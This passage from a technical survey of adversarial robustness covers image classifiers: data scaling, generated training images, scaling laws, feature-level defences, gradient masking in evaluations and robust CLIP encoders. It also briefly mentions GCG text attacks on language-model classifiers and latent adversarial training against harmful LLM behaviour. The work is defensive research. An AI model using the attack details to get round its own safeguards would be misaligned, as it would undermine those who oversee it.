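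Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. On new inputs, a classifier built from one example has an average margin of 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Noise in the single example causes errors in the weights that mostly cancel out on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them. They raise the average absolute weight to about 4.1, so the attack subtracts about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. Averaging ten examples lowers the average absolute weight to about 1.5, so the attack subtracts only about 7,500 and the classifier is still right about 99% of the time.

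In this task, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. If the number of input values, d, increases 100-fold, robustness requires ten times as many examples, while clean accuracy still requires only one example. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer.

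The result depends on the data. If every input value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve there. Rounding doesn't work this way on CIFAR-10. A PGD-trained network in the same study had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 points less than on its training images. The theory makes a shortage of data a plausible cause of that gap, but it doesn't predict how many photographs would close it.

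### Self-training on unlabelled images

Photographs are cheap to collect and expensive to label. In 2019 Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that the extra images hardly need human labels. The basic procedure, called robust self-training, is simple:

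1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Combine the two sets.
4. Train a new classifier adversarially on the combined set.

The Gaussian task shows why this can work. A classifier built from one labelled example can label other clean examples with few mistakes, and averaging many examples with mostly correct labels gives good weights. Uesato and colleagues proved that in a similar simple setting, unlabelled examples are as useful as labelled ones up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, they started with 4,000 labelled images and raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points by adding unlabelled ones. That was over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

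Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web. Their network kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, about six points more than TRADES without the extra images. As a control, they self-trained a network on the same images without adversarial perturbations. It reached 96.4% clean accuracy but had no robustness, so the extra data improves robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

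These results may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because CIFAR-10 is itself a subset of Tiny Images. Few applications have half a million unlabelled photographs that match the training set so well. Tiny Images has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers another reason to look for a substitute.

### Augmentation and weight averaging

Augmentation, the obvious substitute for more data, makes new training images by altering existing ones. Most adversarial training already flips images and shifts them by a few pixels. Stronger forms blank out a square (Cutout), paste in a patch from another image (CutMix) or blend two images and their labels (MixUp). These often help ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues and several later teams found no benefit in adversarial training.

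One explanation is that augmented images stay too close to the originals. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found the nearest neighbour of each MixUp image, measuring distance by the features of an image-recognition network. The neighbour was a training image in 90% of cases and a test image in 4%. Such images add variety around the training images but do little to fill the gaps between them.

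Augmentation did help once researchers combined it with weight averaging, which averages the weights of versions of the network saved during training. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used this combination to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data from 57.20% to 60.07%. Averaging works best when the saved versions are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Without augmentation, robust overfitting makes the later versions less robust, and including them worsens the average. Augmentation delays this decline, leaving more good versions to combine.

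Strong augmentation doesn't help in every setting. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) studied vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Strong augmentation is usually recommended for training them on clean images, but in adversarial training it made them less robust. Light augmentation worked better and didn't lower clean accuracy.

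### Generated images

Gowal and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with pictures from an image generator. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the generator for CIFAR-10 only on the 50,000 original training images. An ordinary classifier, with 95.68% test accuracy, then labelled the generated images, and the robust classifier trained on both sets:

min over θ of α × E_real [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (1 − α) × E_generated [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, ŷ) ].

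Here ŷ is the pseudo-label and α is the share of original images in each batch. In practice they used the TRADES loss and weight averaging.

The next table compares five sources of a million extra images, with the same Wide ResNet and the best α for each source. FID measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. The attack was AutoAttack plus another targeted attack, at 8/255.

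| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| A Gaussian distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM is an early diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Samples from the fitted Gaussian are coloured blurs, yet even they seemed to help a little. (The gain of 0.93 points is only about twice the standard deviation between training runs, so it could partly be luck.)

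Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training program but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their version generates images of a requested class, which then serves as the label. To get a million CIFAR-10 images, they generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets, they kept every generated image. Original images made up 30% of each batch when they used a million generated images and 20% when they used more.

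A Wide ResNet with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width (WRN-70-16), trained with 50 million of these images, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% on clean images. The previous best robust accuracy with the same architecture was 66.10%, using 100 million DDPM images. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 34.64% to 42.67%.

### Separating data, training time and network size

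The record-setting networks are also large and train for a long time, so data alone doesn't explain their robustness. Gowal and colleagues' results allow a rough separation of the effect of data from the effects of network size and training time.

| Network | No generated images | 100 million DDPM images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | 58.50% | 7.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 63.38% | 8.9 |
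| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 66.10% | 9.0 |

Generated images add eight or nine points at every network size. Moving from the smallest network to the largest adds 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them. A ResNet-18 trained with enough generated images beats a WRN-70-16 trained without any, although the larger network has more than 20 times as many weights.

The networks in the right-hand column also trained for longer, but longer training helps only when there is enough data. Wang and colleagues doubled the training time of a WRN-28-10 without generated images, from 400 to 800 passes, and its best AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, the same change raised it from 63.69% to 65.66%, and 2,400 passes brought it to 67.31%. (A pass here means 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set.)

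With training fixed at 400 passes, adding more generated images soon brought little improvement. Robust accuracy was 54.37% with no generated images, 58.85% with 100,000, 62.76% with 500,000 and 63.35% with one million. Going from one million to 50 million added only 1.2 points. A developer with a modest budget therefore gets most of the benefit from the first million images, and needs more only for a larger network or a longer run.

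Augmentation also became redundant. Wang and colleagues tried five stronger forms alongside a million generated images, and none beat simple flips and shifts.

### What the generator adds

Generated images can help adversarial training even when the generator has learned only from the original training images. They would not help in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task. If a developer fitted a Gaussian to ten examples and drew a million new ones from it, the average of the million would be almost exactly the average of the ten. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also applies to any procedure that starts from the same examples, including one that trains a generator. Where generated images do help, then, adversarial training must have been making poor use of the originals.

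Robust overfitting is good evidence that a shortage of data was limiting robustness. In Wang and colleagues' tests without generated images, AutoAttack accuracy fell by nine percentage points between the best stage of training and the end. With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline disappeared. A network that sees the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can memorise how to resist attacks on each one, which is much harder when most of the images are new.

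The generator also has to produce new images that help a classifier learn. Gowal and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour test on DDPM images, and the nearest neighbour was a training image in 29.3% of cases and a test image in 29.2%. The first figure would be much higher if the generator had copied its training set. The generator's design presumably makes it more likely to fill the gaps between photographs in some ways than in others, and the resulting images seem to be good enough for a classifier to learn from.

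Gowal and colleagues proved that, for a classifier of unlimited capacity, the generated images don't need to be realistic. It is enough that the labelling classifier is right on realistic images, that the generator almost never produces an image that is adversarial for that classifier, and that every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. This may explain why coloured blurs helped a little. Real networks have limited capacity, which is better used on realistic images. The labels can also be fairly poor. A WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy when the labelling classifier's accuracy was 74.47%.

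When the original training set is small, adding information from outside data still helps more than generating images from that set alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A million images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The full ImageNet contains many more photographs, so most of that gain probably came from the extra photographs rather than from generation itself.

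The effect of image quality is less clear. Wang and colleagues made deliberately poor images by running EDM for only 5 steps, and robust accuracy was 57.78%, compared with 62.81% for 10 steps and 63.35% for 20. Very poor images clearly reduce robustness, but the last improvement in quality, from an FID of 2.48 to 1.82, added only half a point. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that quality is the main reason generated data works. They suggest, but do not test, that it may help because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also find that networks trained on generated images rely on fewer directions in their internal activations.

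### A scaling law and a predicted ceiling

If more data and larger networks keep helping, one can ask how far they would go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using images of seven quality levels. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

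L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images, almost all of which the network sees only once. The formula, with an adjustment for image quality, predicted the losses well on two sets of images that they had left out of the fit.

Both exponents are small, so the two terms shrink slowly. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much compute.

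The last term, 0.48, is the loss that remains with an infinite network and infinite data. Bartoldson and colleagues convert losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 90%. Imperfect images raise the remaining loss by a factor of (1 + FID)^0.16. At an FID of 1.8, close to that of the best generators in the study, the maximum falls to about 83%.

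The law implied that Wang and colleagues' record network was too large for its training budget. With the same compute, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a point higher. The study's best network, with 366 million weights, trained on 300 million different generated images (some more than once) and reached 73.71%. Another network trained on no real images and still reached 71.7%.

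Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy under attack would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. To measure human accuracy, three members of their group labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the clean versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

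Based on these answers and those of GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer showed the labelled object. Some were only unclear, but for 39% of the invalid images, most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. A perturbation of 8/255 can apparently make a small picture of a horse look like a dog. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

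The finding about invalid images is more convincing than the ceiling. The 90% comes from extending a fitted curve to infinite networks, infinite data and perfect images, all far outside the range of the experiments. A second formula that fitted the data about as well has 0.52 in place of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%. The human figure comes from three colleagues. It also depends on the network, because perturbations made against a more robust network tend to look more meaningful to people. The close match between the two numbers could be a coincidence.

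Bartoldson and colleagues also go too far in calling perfect robustness impossible. The benchmark scores answers against the original labels, and Yang and colleagues' argument implies that some classifier could match all of them. That classifier would not be very desirable, because it would have to label an image "horse" when people see a dog. This is a good reason to remove invalid images from the test.

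### Results since 2024

The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results with generated images, all at 8/255.

| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
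| Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points, but that is over an earlier network at 71.07%. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is about 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues' large vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes, or about 500 million images, the same number as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. A smaller transformer, with a third as many weights as the Wide ResNet WRN-70-16, reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes, slightly more than the Wide ResNet's 70.69%. The transformers also needed more generated data, performing best when it made up 90% of each batch.

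None of this revises the ceiling, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues fit a new scaling law, and 75% is too far below 83% or 90% to test the old one. The original fit used only Wide ResNets, so transformers may well have different constants.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture for text. It trained spam classifiers, built on language models of different sizes, against GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to the input. The compute needed to push the attack's success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), where N is model size. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute, but as models grew, defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. This law doesn't conflict with the earlier one, because it measures the compute needed to resist one attack of fixed strength,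 which is much easier than achieving robustness to every allowed perturbation.

### Cost, scope and other attacks

Training takes a great deal of computation for such a small problem. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, their best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train to sort thumbnail photographs into ten classes. That is about 1/28 of what they estimate for training a language model with 6.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens, and it excludes the computation needed to generate the images.

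Generated data has also made less difference on larger datasets. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points, from 44.44% to 45.30% at 4/255. With a newer generator and four million images, Huang and colleagues raised one pretrained network from 49.40% to 54.34% and another from 51.62% to 54.88%. *VanillaBench* finds that 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models it examined use no additional training data. ImageNet already has over a million photographs, so there may be less to gain.

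Even with more data, a network's robustness depends on the norm used in training. Huang and colleagues attacked Wang and colleagues' best ℓ∞-trained network with ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, and it kept 69.78% accuracy. The same architecture with the same number of generated images kept 84.86% when Wang and colleagues trained it for ℓ2 attacks of nearly the same size. Some of the benefit of more data carries over to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞-trained Wide ResNet kept 62.28% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack without generated images, and a comparable one trained with 20 million kept 70.25%. But the best network, which was larger and used 50 million generated images, was no better against ℓ2 attacks, although its ℓ∞ accuracy was more than three points higher.

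Ordinary training on huge datasets is a poor replacement for adversarial training, even against attacks with no norm limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against black-box changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and shifts in artistic style. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 percentage points in attack success rate, compared with 13.4 points for ten times as many weights. These effects overlap because the larger models also tended to be trained on more data. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

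Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ordinary networks on images covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to cope with new mask shapes but not with new colours, so the benefit again depended on how closely the test attack resembled the training examples.

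## Training the internal representations of image models

A perturbation that is tiny in the image can become large inside the network. The budget ε limits the change to each pixel value but does not directly limit the resulting change in the network's internal activations, or features. If every layer enlarged a change by 20%, 20 layers would enlarge it about 38-fold. Representation-level methods therefore try to defend the features as well as the final answer.

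*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared features from clean and attacked images. In clean images, strong activations were mostly on the object, while in attacked images they also spread across irrelevant background. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) examined the layer just before the class scores. When an undefended network misclassified attacked images of trucks as birds, their features in this layer lay in the middle of those from real bird images.

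Any successful attack has to change the last layer's features, because the class scores depend only on them. These observations therefore don't show that training the features directly helps. That has to be tested by experiment.

### Denoising blocks

Xie and colleagues built smoothing into the network. At each location i in the image, a layer produces a list of activations xᵢ. Their best block uses non-local means, an image-processing technique that replaces each list with a weighted average over all locations:

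yᵢ = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ / Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The weight f depends on the features at the two locations. Averaging suppresses noise but also blurs useful detail, so the block passes the averaged features through a small learned layer and adds the output to the original features. Removing the learned layer lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network failed to train when the block did not add the original features back.

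The table shows their ImageNet results for a ResNet-152 trained with 30-step PGD. The budget was 16/256, and the attacks were targeted at randomly chosen classes.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 62.32% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| PGD training with four denoising blocks | 65.30% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Adversarial logit pairing had the previous best reported result under the 10-step attack, at 27.9%. Most of the improvement over it came from a larger network and well-executed PGD training, and the blocks added only about three percentage points.

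The three-point gain under attack looks genuine, since the attacker could compute gradients through the blocks and the gain held up against 2,000-step attacks. It is less clear that denoising explains the gain, because accuracy on clean images also rose by three points, so the blocks may have made the network better at learning from perturbed images. But blocks without the smoothing helped less under white-box attack, and the blocks made no clear difference in ordinary training.

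Under five black-box attacks at 32/256, smoothing over small neighbourhoods did not improve accuracy, but non-local means still did. Adding four non-local means blocks raised accuracy from 43.1% to 46.4%, and adding one after every residual block (the repeating unit of a ResNet) raised it to 49.5%. A network of this kind won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

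### Metric losses

Mao and colleagues left the architecture alone and changed the loss. Their method uses a triplet of images: an attacked image a′, a clean image p from the same class and a clean image n from another class. It adds this penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

max(0, D(a′, p) − D(a′, n) + α),

where D is a distance based on the angle between two images' features and α is a margin. Suppose α = 0.1 and the attacked image lies 0.4 from its own class and 0.3 from the other. The penalty is 0.2, and it disappears once the attacked image is at least 0.1 closer to its own class. (*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) describes a similar loss that measures distance by the largest difference in any one feature.)

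The choice of n, the image from another class, matters because most such images are already far away in the network's internal representation, so training on them has no effect. Mao and colleagues used the nearest one in the batch. This gave 50.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts, compared with 45.55% for a randomly chosen n and 45.21% for plain PGD training.

Croce and Hein later tested both networks with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracies of 47.41% for the triplet network and 44.04% for the original PGD-trained one, which reduced the lead from 4.8 points to 3.4. The triplet loss therefore still seems to improve on that baseline. But the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues, which used no metric loss, reached 53.42% in the same evaluation.

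Separating the classes in feature space does not guarantee robustness. Mustafa and colleagues (2019) trained a network to keep the hidden features of different classes apart and reported 32.32% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 0.28%.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Another approach moves the search for perturbations into the network. Let h be the layers up to some hidden layer and g the layers after it. The training problem becomes

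min over θ of E [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε′ of L(g(h(x) + η), y) ],

where η perturbs the hidden activations and ε′ is a budget for that layer. The search needs gradients only through g, so each step takes less computation than an attack on the image.

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), Kumari, Singh and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were highly vulnerable to small perturbations of their hidden layers. They fine-tuned such networks to resist these perturbations. Researchers have since applied this approach to language models, for example in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024).

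Pixel values have a fixed range, but the scale of a hidden layer is arbitrary, as with the weights in AWP. It is therefore hard to say what counts as a "small" perturbation, and ε′ has to be chosen by trial and error. Some hidden perturbations also don't correspond to any allowed change in the image, so the network may use capacity to resist attacks that can't happen.

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network had a published robust accuracy of 53.04%. AutoAttack reduced this to 49.12%, which is still five points above the original PGD-trained network. But a plain PGD-trained network from a public code library scored 49.25% in the same evaluation, so the gain may come more from better training settings than from training the hidden layers.

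### Contrastive training without labels

All these methods need to know the correct class of each image. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained robust features without any labels. They started from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two randomly altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, as a pair. With one matching version and several other images, the loss is

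−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the features of the matching pair, each s₋ is the similarity to a different image, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

The attack perturbs one version to raise this loss, so that the network confuses the image with another one. With τ = 0.5 and a single other image, the loss is 0.18 if the similarities are 0.9 to the matching version and 0.1 to the other image. An attack that changes them to 0.3 and 0.7 raises the loss to 1.17. Training then pulls the attacked version back towards the clean ones. To classify images, the developer freezes the features and trains one linear layer on top, which does need labels.

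Kim and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to that of TRADES, and better results against types of attack not used in training. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels raised robustness further. That makes sense, because the label-free loss trains the network to tell apart two photographs of different dogs, which uses some of the network's capacity on distinctions a classifier doesn't need.

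### Feature scattering

On CIFAR-10, the published results for feature scattering were far better than those for the triplet loss or hidden-layer fine-tuning. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argued that ordinary attacks push every image towards the current decision boundary and neglect other directions that matter. They also wanted to avoid label leaking, in which the perturbation itself gives away the correct class. Their search ignores the labels and perturbs a whole batch of images together:

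1. The program adds random noise within the budget to every image.
2. It computes the features of the clean and the perturbed images, and the distance between each clean image and each perturbed one (1 minus the cosine similarity).
3. It finds the cheapest way to match the clean set to the perturbed set. The average distance under that matching is the optimal transport distance.
4. It takes one gradient step that increases this distance, and projects the images back into the budget.
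5. It updates the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly, using softened labels.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for their PGD-trained baseline. Their clean accuracy was also higher. Their strongest white-box attack, 100 steps with the Carlini–Wagner loss, reduced accuracy to 60.6%. Croce and Hein later measured 36.64% under AutoAttack, about seven points below the accuracy of the original PGD-trained network.

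The original results contained warning signs. In a 100-step attack, changing the loss from cross-entropy to Carlini–Wagner lowered accuracy by 8 points, while for the PGD-trained baseline the same change made a difference of at most a point. On CIFAR-100 the gap between the losses was nearly 16 points. Zhang and Wang also trained a network on randomly perturbed images, with everything else unchanged, and it kept 29.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Training on noise normally gives almost no robustness, so some other part of the recipe, plausibly the heavy label softening, was probably weakening the attack.

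The results of AutoAttack's individual attacks also suggest gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 59.12%, while the gradient-based Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 64.42%. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, leaving 37.29%.

The transport distance used in the search can also miss perturbations that swap features between images. Suppose a batch contains one cat and one dog, and a perturbation gives each the features of the other. Each perturbed image might lie 0.8 from its own clean version but only 0.1 from the other animal's. The matching with the smallest total distance pairs each perturbed image with the other animal's clean image, so the transport distance is just 0.1. The search would rate this perturbation as weak, even though the classifier would get both images wrong. In Zhang and Wang's tests,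 comparing each image only with its own clean version gave 57.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD instead of 70.5%, so the matching that hides such swaps accounted for much of the apparent gain.

Zhang and Xu (2020) followed with a method that moves each image's features towards those of another image and adjusts the label to match. The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results of these methods at 8/255 with those of methods that kept an ordinary attack on the classification loss. The AutoAttack figures are from Croce and Hein.

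| Method | Search during training | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Raises the classification loss | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Triplet loss | Raises the classification loss | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Hidden-layer fine-tuning | Starts from an adversarially trained network | 87.80% | 53.04% | 49.12% |
| Feature scattering | Raises feature distance across the batch | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
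| Zhang and Xu | Moves features towards another image | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |

The methods that kept the ordinary attack, or started from a network trained with it, lost about three or four points under AutoAttack. The two that replaced it lost 24 and 32 points and ended up less robust than plain PGD training. Five networks are a small sample, and the methods differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the min-max problem. In the replacement methods, the search maximises one quantity while the weight update minimises another, so the search is not directed towards the perturbations that most damage the classifier. Using feature distance does not by itself create this mismatch, since Kim and colleagues also attack features but train against the same loss that their attack raises.

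### Changing the activations of a trained network

More recent work adds small components to networks that already use adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, don't retrain the network at all. They run the training set through it once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of activations that respond to the same pattern at different locations. Before each activation function, they then insert the rule

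output μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise.

With μ = 1.0, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, activations of 0.93 and 1.08 both become 1.0, while 1.3 is unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them.

MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the strongest public networks at almost no cost in clean accuracy:

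| Dataset and norm | Before | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% |

The model in the first row starts from Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and scores slightly above the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues' vision transformer. But the rule is flat around the mean, so it has zero gradient there. If a channel's activations were normally distributed, α = 0.2 would block the gradient for about 16% of the activations. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and ran two further tests on a ResNet-18.

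In one test, Square Attack left 60.30% accuracy with MeanSparse and 57.37% without it. This is weaker support than it seems, because a random search also needs to detect small improvements, which the flat region can hide. The other test was an adaptive attack that avoids using its perturbation on activations the rule would reset. At α = 0.2, it lowered accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD to 53.56%, still above the unmodified network's 51.56%. But Auto-PGD, with no adaptation, had already cut the same modified network to 50.37%, so the adaptive result is little evidence of worst-case accuracy.

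A better test would compute gradients as if the rule left activations unchanged, the method Athalye and colleagues used against defences that clean up the image. The approximation should be good, since the rule moves each activation by at most ασ. Until someone reports that test, the gains of about two points remain provisional. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) reports it for a different thresholding step built into the network, where robustness stayed stable. It also checks its gradients against numerical estimates, which shows that they are correct, but correct gradients can still be useless to an attacker.

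Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, train their component, called A3, together with the network. It learns a mask that selects some channels, then computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

where s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total for the selected channels. It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ = 9,999 and s₂ = 999, then f = 0.75, so the selected channels shrink to a quarter of their size and the rest to three quarters. During training, A3 also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1.75 and 1.25, and the loss pushes the network to classify better with the shrunken activations than with the amplified ones.

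On a PGD-trained ResNet-18, A3 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack the gain was 3.0 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained with A3 but switched it off for testing, the network kept 51.56% under PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Running A3 at test time therefore adds seven points against PGD but only about half a point against AutoAttack, which helps explain the difference between the two gains. Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from A3's effect on training.

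Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking by adding attack steps, raising the budget and confirming that Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks. A3 passed these standard checks, but passing them proves little, and the researchers report no attack designed for A3. They also compared seven other add-ons on the same network. Two that suppress suspect channels, CAS and CIFS, improved results under PGD but lowered AutoAttack accuracy, to 43.40% and 43.65%. The other five gained one to two points. A3 and the seven others all scored below the 50.5% that Pan and Yao obtained for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with averaged weights.

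### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Training the features directly is more clearly useful when many tasks share them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the model learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It can then classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes, without training on those classes. Other systems use CLIP's image encoder to give a language model visual input. An attack on the encoder can therefore affect all of these uses, and a defence tied to one list of classes may not protect the others.

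TeCoA, introduced in 2022, fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial examples from a labelled dataset such as ImageNet. The attack moves an image's embedding away from the text embedding of its correct class, and training moves it back. This is PGD training with text embeddings in place of the usual final layer. It also makes the encoder more robust on other datasets, but the encoder can lose information that other tasks need, because the loss only trains it to distinguish the training classes.

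FARE, introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new encoder φ to minimise

max over δ in S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

In FARE, the attack perturbs an image to move its embedding as far as possible from the one the original model gives the clean image, and training updates the weights to bring the two embeddings back together. Unlike feature scattering, FARE compares each perturbed image only with its own clean version and uses the same loss to find the perturbation and update the weights.

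A short calculation shows why this preserves other abilities. Suppose the maximum for some image is r². Then every attacked embedding lies within r of the original clean embedding, and so does the new clean embedding, since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. For any linear classifier built on the original encoder, with weights w_a and w_b for two classes, the difference between the two scores can change by at most r‖w_a − w_b‖. If the original difference was larger than that, the classifier gives the same answer with the new encoder, both on the clean image and under attack. For example, if r = 0.3 and ‖w_a − w_b‖ = 1, a class that led by 0.5 still leads by at least 0.2.

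The argument covers every such classifier, including ones nobody had in mind during training. For the same reason, a developer can put a FARE encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model. The argument isn't a certificate of robustness, because training only estimates the maximum with PGD, and r may be larger for images unlike those used in fine-tuning.

FARE's drawback is that its training aims to preserve everything in the original embedding, including details that are easy to attack and irrelevant to a given task. TeCoA can discard such details, which helps on the classes it trains on. PMG-AFT, a later method, combines the two aims with a text-based loss and a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Perturbation budgets in this research typically range from 1/255 to 4/255, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with CIFAR-10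 results at 8/255.

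## Adversarial training of language models

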